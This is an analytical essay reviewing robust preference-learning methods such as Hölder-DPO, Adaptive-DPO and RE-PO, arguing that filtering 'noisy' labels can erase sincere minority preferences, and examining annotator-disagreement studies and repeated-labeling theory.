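If a share $\epsilon$ of labels has probability zero and all other labels have equal probabilities, the formula returns exactly $\epsilon$. But because $p$ and $p^\gamma$ rise and fall together, the estimate is positive whenever the labels' probabilities differ. It measures how spread out the probabilities are, and mistakes are only one reason for that spread. For the 70/30 pair with no mistakes and a model that fits it perfectly, the estimated contamination is 13.5%. Hölder-DPO at its default goes past that fit and pushes the probability of A toward 1, which raises the estimate toward 30%.

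The procedure does well when the dissenting labels really are flips. In the film-review experiment with 40% of labels flipped, 93% of the labels it listed at the default setting were flips. But it estimated that only 24% of labels were contaminated, so it listed too few. At $\gamma=8$ the estimate rose to 44%, but only 79% of the listed labels were flips. Without artificial flips to compare against, a developer couldn't tell which estimate was more accurate.

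Detection was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a curated version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4's answers replace poor responses. Swapped pairs are probably easy to spot there because the preferred answers come from GPT-4.

### Eight hundred against two hundred

Suppose 1,000 annotators compare a concise and a detailed answer to the same prompt. Of these, 800 prefer the concise answer and 200 prefer the detailed one, but 5% of each group mistakenly mark the answer they don't prefer.

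| Annotators | Labels for "concise" | Labels for "detailed" |
|---|---|---|
| 800 who prefer concise | 760 | 40 (slips) |
| 200 who prefer detailed | 10 (slips) | 190 |
| Total | 770 | 230 |

The true error rate is 5%. If training makes the model almost certain that people prefer the concise answer, the estimated contamination approaches 23%, and the procedure flags all 230 "detailed" labels as errors. Only 40 of them, or 17%, are errors. The other 190 are all the valid labels that the minority gave. Of the minority's 200 labels, only the 10 mistaken ones remain, because they agree with the majority. The cleaned dataset has 770 labels, all favoring the concise answer.

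A better estimate of the error rate would not solve this. Suppose the developer knows that the rate is 5% and deletes only 50 labels. All 230 candidates have the same probability, so sorting cannot put the slips first, and on average only about 9 of the 50 deleted labels will be slips. In a real dataset, most labels concern different pairs, so the probabilities will not all tie, but a slip and a sincere minority vote on the same pair will still get the same probability.

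The share of true errors on the list is also a poor guide to what happens to the minority. If only 20 of the 1,000 annotators preferred the detailed answer, there would be 68 "detailed" labels, 49 of them slips. Deleting them all would look fairly accurate, since 72% are true errors, but it would still remove all 19 of the minority's valid labels.

### What the audit of Anthropic's data found

Fujisawa and colleagues also applied the procedure to Anthropic's HH data without flipping any labels. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Phi-2 on the raw data and estimated the contamination at about 25%, the highest of the three datasets they examined. They then deleted the pairs the procedure had flagged, retrained with several losses, and had a GPT-4 model compare each new response with the preferred response in a test set. Win rates rose for every loss, and plain DPO on the cleaned data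 did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data.

When Fujisawa and colleagues read the deleted pairs, they noticed that many of the prompts asked for something a model should refuse and that both responses often supplied information anyway. In one example, a user going to a party asks how to snort cocaine. The chosen response reassures the user and begins to suggest something to try. The rejected response offers pictures or a short video. The researchers reason that the annotator marked the rejected response as worse because it was more informative. They argue that it should have won on helpfulness and that the label is therefore flipped.

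That conclusion depends on which criterion the annotator used, and HH merges helpfulness and harmlessness labels. An annotator who looks for the less harmful response and picks the vaguer answer about cocaine has made no mistake. The criterion is hidden context, which is why distributional preference learning, a method covered later, was tried on HH.

This could explain some of the 25%. The concentration on harmful requests fits the explanation well, because that is where the two criteria conflict. A user asking how to bake bread seldom forces a choice between help and safety. Random slips should turn up about equally often on every topic. But the model receives the prompt as input, so it could learn that caution wins when the prompt is about cocaine, as with the condolence messages, and the cautious labels would then stop being improbable. Hidden context can therefore account only for labels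 where the prompt doesn't reveal the criterion, or where the model hasn't learned the exception. The second case may be common, since a redescending loss does little to make a model learn exceptions.

There is a duller possibility too. When both responses are bad, annotators may have no real preference and choose almost at random.

Two checks would help decide between these explanations. Developers could count how many of the deleted pairs came from each part of HH. They could also reverse the suspicious labels instead of deleting them, which should help at least as much if the labels are flips. In the cocaine example, reversing the label would train the model to offer the pictures, which few developers would consider a correction. Deleting the pair may improve the model simply because neither response was worth imitating. Until someone runs these checks, it is safer to read the 25% as an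 estimate of how much of HH a single ranking fits badly than as a count of mistakes.

### The majority as the target

Fujisawa and colleagues say in their impact statement that they take the majority opinion in the data as the true target and treat minority opinions that deviate from it as noise to filter out. They consider this reasonable for removing toxicity or following instructions, where most people share a standard. They write that disregarding minority voices is inappropriate and potentially harmful in opinion formation and deliberative dialogue, and they recommend methods that account for underrepresented groups. They also cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in social choice theory that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy every reasonable requirement at once.

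They describe their position as utilitarian, which seems wrong. A utilitarian adds up how much each person gains or loses, while counting the people on each side ignores the size of their losses. In the Pell Grant example, a utilitarian could well side with the minority.

Their distinction is sensible but hard to apply. A general dialogue dataset contains instructions, requests for advice and political questions, and the procedure computes one estimate for all of them. The necklace prompt looks like instruction following, but careful annotators disagreed about it. To apply the distinction, a developer would have to decide, before running the procedure, whether each prompt has a shared standard.

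Other work on robust training does not make this distinction. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists human subjectivity as a source of noise, along with irrational behavior and annotators who judge differently at different times. It describes this noise as persistent and unlikely to be removed by more data or better curation. That is plausible for subjectivity, but if a difference of opinion persists despite careful data collection, that is a reason to model it rather than treat it as noise.

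### Methods that recognize disagreement and suppress it

*When Preferences Diverge* separates two causes of minority labels in image preference data. The first is error, such as laziness or misreading the task. The second is subjective divergence, such as personal taste, cultural differences and stylistic preferences, which the paper calls valid but niche. To illustrate this divergence, the researchers showed 25 people two images for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen preferred the left image and seven the right. The dataset, Pick-a-Pic, records the right image as the winner, so its only label for this pair reflects the minority view.

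Their method, Adaptive-DPO, reduces the influence of both kinds. It compares several versions of the model, namely the current one and a running average of its past, and computes two numbers for each label. One number, $c$, is high when the versions on average give the label a low probability. The other, $s$, is the variance of their margins, and it is high when they vary a lot. The product $u = s\,c$ sets the label's weight:

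$$W = \frac{1}{1 + k_1 u}$$

With $k_1 = 10$, the value used for the smaller of two image generators, a label with $c=0.9$ and $s=0.2$ has a weight of about 0.36. A second term in the loss strengthens training on labels with a low $u$.

The paper calls the two numbers intra-annotator confidence and inter-annotator stability, but these "annotators" are versions of one model, and the calculation uses no information about any person. The researchers expect $c$ to catch errors, because the model easily learns the pattern that an error violates, and $s$ to catch subjective labels, because the model's judgments of them vary. If that were right, the two numbers could help a developer delete Cleo's label and keep Ben's, but multiplying them loses that distinction. The researchers checked that labels with a high $u$ are more often flipped, but a test on flipped labels can't show whether $s$ identifies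 subjective ones.

They think the problem is mostly confined to images. They argue that preferences about text rest on simple criteria such as length or accuracy, so noise in text data is mainly error. But Ana and Ben disagree about length.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use information about people where they have it. They assume that each pair has one noise-free preference and that annotator $k$ reports it correctly with probability $\eta_k$, the annotator's reliability. Their method relies on expectation-maximization, a standard technique for fitting a model that contains unobserved quantities. It alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability $w$ that a label is correct:

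$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

The second trains the language model with $w$ as a soft label and moves each $\eta_k$ toward the average $w$ of that annotator's labels. The loss for a pair is $-w\log p - (1-w)\log(1-p)$, so the pair's weight, as defined in the previous section, is $w-p$. The main experiments start with a reliability of 0.9. At that value, a label with a probability of 1% has a $w$ of about 0.08 and a weight of about 0.07, compared with 0.99 under DPO.

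Cao and colleagues write that the loss reverses the direction of training for a noisy label. Their algorithm computes $w$ from the current model, and in that case the reversal happens only when $\eta_k$ is below one half. When $\eta_k$ is above one half, $w$ is always larger than $p$, and training still moves the model weakly toward the label.

A consistent minority annotator's estimated reliability can fall below one half, however. Suppose one of the 200 annotators who prefer detailed answers labels many pairs of a concise and a detailed answer, and the model is already almost certain that concise is better. About 95% of the annotator's labels then have a $w$ near zero, and the 5% that mistakenly favor the concise answer have a $w$ near one. The estimated reliability falls to about 5%, while an equally careful annotator from the majority gets about 95%. From then on, the minority annotator's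 sincere votes for detailed answers train the model toward concise ones. If only a third of the pairs depended on length and the annotator shared the majority's preferences on the rest, the estimate would be about 65%, and the labels would only lose weight.

Cao and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the true reliabilities if the model already matches the true preferences. Without this assumption, the labels on one contested pair cannot distinguish disagreement from error. As with rDPO's flip rate, a 70/30 split in the labels fits a divided population that never errs and a unanimous one with a reliability of 0.7 equally well.

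Their main experiments use data without annotator identities, so they treat all labels as coming from one virtual annotator. They also trained on MultiPref, which has 227 identified annotators and which they describe as containing genuine disagreement. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses, Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1% with their method. Most annotators were estimated to be highly reliable, but some received lower estimates, and their labels were given less weight. Those lower estimates could reflect carelessness, or unusual preferences among careful annotators.

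### Why flipped labels cannot reveal the harm

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from two kinds of test. In one, researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs and measure how well the trained model still performs. In the other, they train on unmodified data and score the model with a single judge or with reward models.

A randomly swapped label reflects nobody's opinion. Tests that add such swaps treat the original labels as correct, so ignoring a swapped label can only help, and the tests never penalize a method for ignoring a sincere one. Random swaps also fall evenly across the data, whereas minority preferences cluster in certain people and topics. *When Preferences Diverge* concedes this point, calling artificial minority labels intrinsically different from real ones. Random swaps also overwrite some real minority labels. If 100 of 1,000 labels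 express a minority view, swapping 20% of all labels at random turns 20 of those into majority labels and adds 180 false minority labels, leaving 260 minority labels of which only 80 are sincere.

The paper therefore also reports results without swaps. Adaptive-DPO scored 0.43 on ImageReward, a model that predicts how much people will like an image, compared with 0.16 for ordinary DPO. But ImageReward and the other three scoring models in the experiment each give an image one score for everybody. A generator whose images suited the eighteen better but no longer suited the seven would do well on all four.

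In a further experiment, the researchers relabeled the dataset by a majority vote of the original human label and the same four scoring models, so a human choice survived only if at least two of the models agreed with it. Training on the new labels with ordinary DPO raised the ImageReward score to 0.32. Because ImageReward was one of the models that voted, some improvement was likely whether the vote had corrected errors or overruled genuine differences in taste.

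Averages over real people can hide the same thing. In the 800/200 example, a model that always predicts "concise" agrees with 770 of the 1,000 recorded labels, an accuracy of 77%. It agrees with 95% of the majority's labels and 5% of the minority's. If the developer cleaned the test set in the same way as the training set, the model's accuracy would be 100%. Two judges who both like concise answers would be just as satisfied. Cao and colleagues repeated their MultiPref evaluation with another language model as judge and found similar gains, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but not how people with unusual preferences fared.

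A test can detect such harm only if it reports results separately for people who disagree. A brief search found no test of a robust loss that does this. Jian and Yang (2026) come closest in *TPO*. They compare several losses, including Dr. DPO, which favors pairs the model already fits, by average accuracy and by accuracy on the worst of six groups. The table gives accuracy in percent for two small models, first on test data like the training data and then after a change in the reward function that determines the preferences.

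| Model and test data | DPO, average | DPO, worst group | Dr. DPO, average | Dr. DPO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, unchanged | 86.9 | 77.8 | 84.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, changed preferences | 82.9 | 78.2 | 82.2 | 75.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, unchanged | 88.8 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, changed preferences | 86.9 | 81.4 | 82.9 | 78.9 |

On Qwen, Dr. DPO's worst-group accuracy was higher than DPO's in two of the paper's five test conditions and lower in three. On LLaMA, it was lower in all five, but so was average accuracy, by similar amounts in most conditions. These results show no clear sign that the loss improves accuracy for other groups at the expense of one.

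The experiment could hardly have produced such a sign, because Jian and Yang clustered prompts and responses by their text instead of grouping people, and reward functions supplied the preferences. A model can use the text to identify the cluster, but not to determine whether the annotator was Ana or Ben.

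## What annotators actually disagree about

Papers on robust training often justify their methods with the statistic that 20–40% of preference labels are noise. The human data behind this figure seem to measure only how often two people chose differently, which includes both sincere disagreements like Ben's and mistakes like Cleo's. If that many labels were all mistakes, removing them might justify losing some sincere minority labels.

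### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

In *PORT*, Zhu and colleagues write that 20–40% of the annotations in common datasets contain "labeling errors", citing only *ROPO*. In *ROPO*, Liang and colleagues give the same range for "preference noise", which includes ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones, and cite seven earlier papers. The range seems to have first appeared in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). They call a preference noisy when it disagrees with the ground truth, such as an expert's preference, and list noise rates from earlier work. Most of these rates are for AI judges and reward models. The only rate for human annotators is 19–37% on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots.

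That entry cites *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which 58 people compared chatbot answers. Two randomly chosen people agreed 81% of the time when both named a winner, and 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third option. Subtracting these from 100% gives 19% and 37%. The entry for AI judges on MT-Bench, 15–34%, likewise matches 100% minus GPT-4's rates of agreement with people. Zheng and colleagues used the human votes as the gold standard for testing AI judges and did not check them against correct answers. Gao and colleagues also call the annotators crowd workers, although most were graduate students whom Zheng and colleagues considered experts.

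So the 19–37% is a rate of disagreement. The 19% counts only opposite choices, while the upper end also includes cases where one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. Even if mistakes caused all the opposite choices, the error rate would probably be lower than 19%. Suppose each question has one right answer and every annotator errs with probability $e$. Two annotators then differ when exactly one errs, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. Setting this to 0.19 gives an $e$ of about 11%. Errors that cluster on hard questions would raise the estimate, to 19% at most if nobody does worse than chance. But we would also see 19% disagreement if nobody erred and 11% of people sincerely held the minority view on each question.

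A better agreement statistic does not distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 83% raw agreement between human judges on MT-Bench but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction makes the judges look less consistent, but it still counts both kinds of disagreement the same way.

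Zheng and colleagues collected one piece of evidence about why choices differed. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. So in at least 41% of cases, people kept their choice even though they considered the opposite one reasonable. The 34% may not all be corrected mistakes either, since a good argument can change a sincere preference.

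The figure has affected advice to developers on handling data. Liang and colleagues recommend filtering out 20% of pairs, and say this setting works because the noise rate is generally 20–30%, citing Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues found that ten percentage points of additional noise could lower a model's win rate by 20 to 30 points, but only when more than 40% of labels were already noisy. When fewer than 30% were noisy, the loss was under 10 points. Liang and colleagues repeat the 30-point figure without this condition. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a reward model defined the correct preferences, so all of the noise was error.

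### Reasons for opposite labels

To find out why annotators choose differently, Zhang and colleagues examined the pairs in two datasets whose creators had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators labeled each pair, saying which response was better and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

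Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if its annotators favored different responses and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions.

These rates alone would not rule out error. If annotators all had the same preference but slipped on 10% of their labels, four annotators would still split on 34% of pairs, and three annotators on 27%. The argument that most disagreement is sincere therefore depends on what Zhang and colleagues found when they read the diverging pairs. They sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes:

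| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
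| Errors | False or broken content in a response | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons. One underspecified prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are sensible readings of the request. For a prompt about designing a video game in which players overthrow the US government, one response refuses and the other complies.

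Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements come from individual preferences. Their conclusion conflicts with the view in *When Preferences Diverge* that noise in text data is mainly error. Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets.

The errors in the last row of the table are in the responses, so the row does not show the share of mislabels. An annotator may have missed a false statement, or may have noticed it and considered it minor. Missing it is one of the hard-to-classify cases described earlier, while considering it minor is genuine disagreement about how much an error matters.

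The taxonomy has no category for an annotator's own slip. If only Ana and Cleo had labeled the necklace pair, Cleo's slip would have been the sole reason their labels differed. A coder who saw how much the two responses differ in length would very likely have attributed the disagreement to verbosity. Most pairs of responses differ somewhat in length or layout, so a coder can usually find such a reason. The 75% therefore measures how often a plausible reason was available, which is higher than the share of cases in which it was the actual reason. It would help to know how often coders find the same differences in pairs on which all annotators agreed.

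The percentages are also rough. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each. Agreement was moderate when coders had to name exactly the same set of causes, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A measure that gives credit for partly matching sets was 0.68 and 0.62. With samples this small, a share of 24% could be off by 8 to 12 points. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts, as the safety row shows.

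Even so, the main finding is hard to explain if all dissent is error. A slip should be about as likely on a pair of similar responses as on a pair where one refuses and the other complies. Reading the pairs also turned up many disputes that careful people would obviously have. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favor one response about as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs with high agreement, even when trained on every individual label, so they developed reward models that predict a distribution of scores.

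### More than one acceptable answer

A forced choice cannot record that an annotator would have been happy with either response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often annotators in Malaysia would have been happy with either. They chose Malaysia because its ethnic, religious and regional groups often approach the same question differently.

The date of Malaysia's independence illustrates the problem. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Someone from Sabah has good reason to prefer 1963 as the answer, while someone from Kuala Lumpur may find 1957 obvious. If most labels in a dataset favor 1957, a vote for 1963 will look like a factual mistake. So even a question that appears to have one right answer can produce genuine disagreement, and a developer who exempted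 only "subjective" prompts from noise filtering would probably not exempt this one.

Chua and colleagues took topics from Malaysian online discussions and had a language model turn them into prompts about situations where a person's background might affect what counts as a good answer. They collected one response to each prompt from each of three language models, then randomly assigned three of 20 participants to each of 107 prompts. Participants marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept all three responses or none.

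On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three raters. A method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others and distort how much support they had. A majority accepted the first-position response on 79 prompts and the third-position response on 73, but the first won on 57 prompts and the third on only 14.

The 79% mostly reflects how lenient the participants were. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted each response with a 65% chance regardless of its content, at least two of three raters would have accepted a given response 72% of the time. At least two of the three responses would then have reached that threshold on 80% of prompts, which is almost exactly the observed result. Participants presumably did not answer at random, because they gave reasons, and Chua and colleagues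 describe discarded responses that fit a coherent local, practical or cultural point of view. Those reasons are better evidence of distinct points of view than the 79% is.

Three raters per prompt is also very few. A response that only 30% of the population would accept still has a 22% chance of getting at least two of the three votes. And because the researchers did not balance the raters for each prompt by background, the votes on a prompt cannot show which groups accepted which response. Chua and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate the country's preferences.

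Accepting a response is also different from preferring it. Ana could find the short necklace answer acceptable and still choose the long one every time. The study's finding is therefore closer to overlap than to disagreement. It still matters for preference training, because DPO lowers the probability of whichever response the annotator rejected, however good that response was.

Chua and colleagues cite a survey that shows real disagreement more directly. In 2024 the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian polling organization, asked young people about privileges for Bumiputera, which covers Malays and other indigenous groups. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% favored equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favored equal treatment. If a dataset pooled these answers without recording who gave them, the near-even split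 would look random.

### Labels without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels are neither mistakes nor sincere preferences, because the annotator had no stable preference to report. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later experiments showed that wording changes choices. For example, a 90% survival rate appeals to people more than a 10% mortality rate.

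Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response. The examples and counts in the table come from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot responses. The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classified these cases by hand.

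| Type | Meaning | Example from one annotator | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask the question better and interpret with caution |
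| Measurement artifact | The rating reflects confusion or inattention | A response that only repeats the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | A response that agrees with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training, with pluralistic methods |

Under the definitions used here, a non-attitude is a mislabel because it does not express the annotator's preference. But it has no correct label, so reversing it would not improve the data. A constructed preference is harder to classify. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing response A three times out of four can count as a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They are more worried about choices that change with the wording or order of presentation.

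They propose four tests of whether a label reflects something stable:

- Temporal consistency: the annotator gives the same answer to the same item at a later time.
- Framing consistency: the answer stays the same when only the wording changes.
- Order consistency: the answer stays the same when the two responses swap places.
- Cross-item consistency: the annotator takes a coherent position across different items that involve the same value.

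These tests compare annotators with themselves instead of with the majority, which is an important advantage over the reliability estimates of the previous section. Ben would probably pick the short necklace answer again and pass a repeat test, while Cleo would probably not repeat the slip. The tests cannot detect when people consistently read "helpful" in different ways. Ghafouri and colleagues, like Kraus and Kroll, see such differences as a fault in the instructions.

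The evidence from PRISM is weaker than the argument. All 44 cases are inconsistent by design, so they cannot show what share of labels are non-attitudes, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. The coders also classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so it is not very surprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, the topics that most concern the paper. It is also unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. In the main text, 136 of 683 similar pairs are inconsistent (20%), but in an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 are (55%).

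Ratings can also change when choices would not. Someone who gives a response 87 points one day and 54 the next may be using the scale differently, and might still prefer it to the same alternative on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be more direct than rating in the abstract.

Researchers studied framing using PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them equivalent in meaning. In those three pairs, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, both prompts asked for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0.

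The reactor prompts may not be quite equivalent, however. The first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks for a plan to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Annotators rated the first prompt 15 points higher on average. They may have been responding to the wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or to a real difference between what sounds like sabotage and what sounds like reckless engineering. A pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence. Its two versions had nearly the same average rating, 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. These differences went in both directions and canceled out, so they are hard to explain by one version simply being worse.

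Ghafouri and colleagues make a good case that some labels would change if annotators were asked again, which limits what we can conclude from Zhang and colleagues. An annotator with an understandable reason for preferring the shorter of two responses might still have chosen the longer one on another day. Disagreements with significant preferences on both sides are probably the most stable, but neither paper tested this by asking the same people to compare the same pairs again.

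### What an inconsistency filter removes

The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. This would be a strong argument for filtering if those annotators were careless or had no opinion.

The filter does not use repeated ratings, though, because PluriHarms has none. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three models agreed. For every annotator who had rated at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated

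$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of that annotator's ratings, drawn at random}}$$

They read a ratio far below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, one near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and one far above 1 as a sign of pronounced instability.

Prompts within a theme can differ widely in harmfulness. Suppose two annotators each rate the same five prompts about self-harm. One finds the whole subject dangerous and gives 90, 95, 100, 100 and 95. The other separates requests for safety advice from requests for methods and gives 10, 30, 60, 90 and 100. The variances are 14 and 1,176. If five random ratings from either annotator have an expected variance of 1,000, dividing by it gives ratios of 0.014 and about 1.2. The first annotator's preferences therefore appear very stable and the second's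 hardly stable at all, even if each would repeat their ratings exactly a month later.

Under the paper's own framing test, annotators should draw such distinctions. In one pair of similar questions about self-injury, the question that mentions wanting to avoid the risks counts as less harmful. An annotator who follows this reasoning gets a higher variance within the theme, and so a higher inconsistency score.

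This could also explain much of the link between inconsistency and leniency. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than those with above-median ratios, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments lean toward permissiveness. But on a scale that ends at 100, someone whose ratings in a theme average 96 has little room to vary. The variance cannot exceed 384, compared with 2,500 for ratings that average 50. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if every annotator were perfectly stable. (The abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but if the filter drops the more inconsistent half, the overall average should move by only about half as much.)

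Whether the filter removes some groups more than others depends on how one defines a group. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether demographic, ideological, psychological or behavioral traits predict inconsistency, and found that they explain little or none of it. This is evidence against the idea that the filter mainly excludes one demographic group. They note that small effects remain possible, and a sample of 100 annotators will include very few people from any small minority. Such effects are worth checking for because Ali and colleagues, cited by Chua and colleagues, found that the demographic make-up of annotators changes how a trained model behaves.

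The filter disproportionately removes people who see less harm in the prompts. Some of them may have been inattentive, while others may have thought carefully about each prompt and found many of them harmless. A developer who drops them all will train a more cautious model and may believe they have removed only noise. Asking a sample of the excluded annotators to rate the same prompts again would show how many of them were inconsistent.

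## What the data must contain to tell error from disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking people the same question again supplies information that no number of ordinary preference labels contains, so repeated questions are useful for more than checking one filter. They analyze one preference pair at a time and assume nothing about scores or reward models, so a better loss cannot recover this information from ordinary labels.

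### Three quantities behind a label

Suppose many annotators compare response A with response B. Each annotator has a type, which covers anything stable about the person that affects the answer, such as values, taste or how they read the guidelines. An annotator of a given type prefers A, prefers B or has no strict preference, each with some probability. For that type, $a$ is the probability of having no strict preference, and $m$ is the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B. For example, someone who picks A nine times out of ten and B otherwise has $m = 0.8$ and $a = 0$, while someone who always picks B has $m = -1$.

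Saravanan and colleagues then define three quantities for the whole population:

- Average direction, $\mu$, is the mean of $m$. It runs from −1 (everyone prefers B) to 1 (everyone prefers A).
- Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance of $m$. It is 0 if all annotators lean the same way to the same degree, however often each of them wavers, and 1 if two equal camps never waver.
- The share with no strict preference, $\alpha$, is the mean of $a$. (It has nothing to do with ROPO's setting or Krippendorff's statistic, which use the same letter.)

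In the model, people who have no preference but must choose flip a fair coin. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator's label favors A is then

$$\frac{1+\mu}{2}$$

This formula does not include $\tau$ or $\alpha$, so a developer can infer $\mu = 0.4$ from a 70/30 split in favor of A, but cannot infer the other two quantities.

Three imaginary populations from the paper show how much this leaves out. All of them split 50/50 when they have to choose.

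| Population | μ | τ | α | One person asked twice | With a "no preference" button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers differ half the time | 50/50 |
| Two equal camps never waver | 0 | 1 | 0 | Answers never differ | 50/50 |
| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 0 | 1 | Answers differ half the time | All press the button |

Since the forced-choice records look the same, a procedure that uses only those records will report two camps equally often in both populations, no matter how many records it has. If it correctly reports two camps 90% of the time when they exist, it will also report two camps 90% of the time when everyone is choosing at random.

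The paper also derives exactly which combinations remain possible. Since $|m|$ is at most $1-a$, $m^2$ is too, and averaging over annotators gives $\mu^2 + \tau \le 1 - \alpha$. Similarly, $\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|$. For a 70/30 split, up to 60% of annotators could have no preference, and persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeated labels remove the uncertainty about $\tau$. If we code a label for A as 1 and a label for B as −1, the product of two labels is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The chance that they differ is therefore $(1 - m)/2$, where $m$ is the average product.

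Two labels from different, randomly chosen annotators are independent, and their average product is $\mu^2$. Two labels from one annotator share that person's $m$. If the person answers afresh each time, the average product for that person is $m^2$, and the mean of $m^2$ over all annotators is $\mu^2 + \tau$. Subtracting one chance from the other gives

$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2} - \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

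where $D_{\text{between}}$ is the rate at which two people disagree and $D_{\text{within}}$ is the rate at which one person gives two different answers. Doubling the gap gives persistent disagreement.

In each population below, 70% of labels favor A, so two randomly chosen people disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers | Gap | τ |
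|---|---|---|---|---|
| All share one noisy preference and pick A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0 points | 0 |
| Camps of 70% and 30% never waver | 42% | 0% | 42 points | 0.84 |
| Camps of 75% and 25% slip 10% of the time | 42% | 18% | 24 points | 0.48 |

Suppose 75% of annotators prefer one response, 25% prefer the other, and each annotator slips 10% of the time. The record then splits 70/30, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If an annotator answers the same comparison twice, the two answers differ when exactly one is a slip, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. rDPO lacks this information about how often an annotator's answers differ. If everyone had the same preference and the 30% were all slips, an annotator's two answers would differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, so a rate of 18% rules out that explanation.

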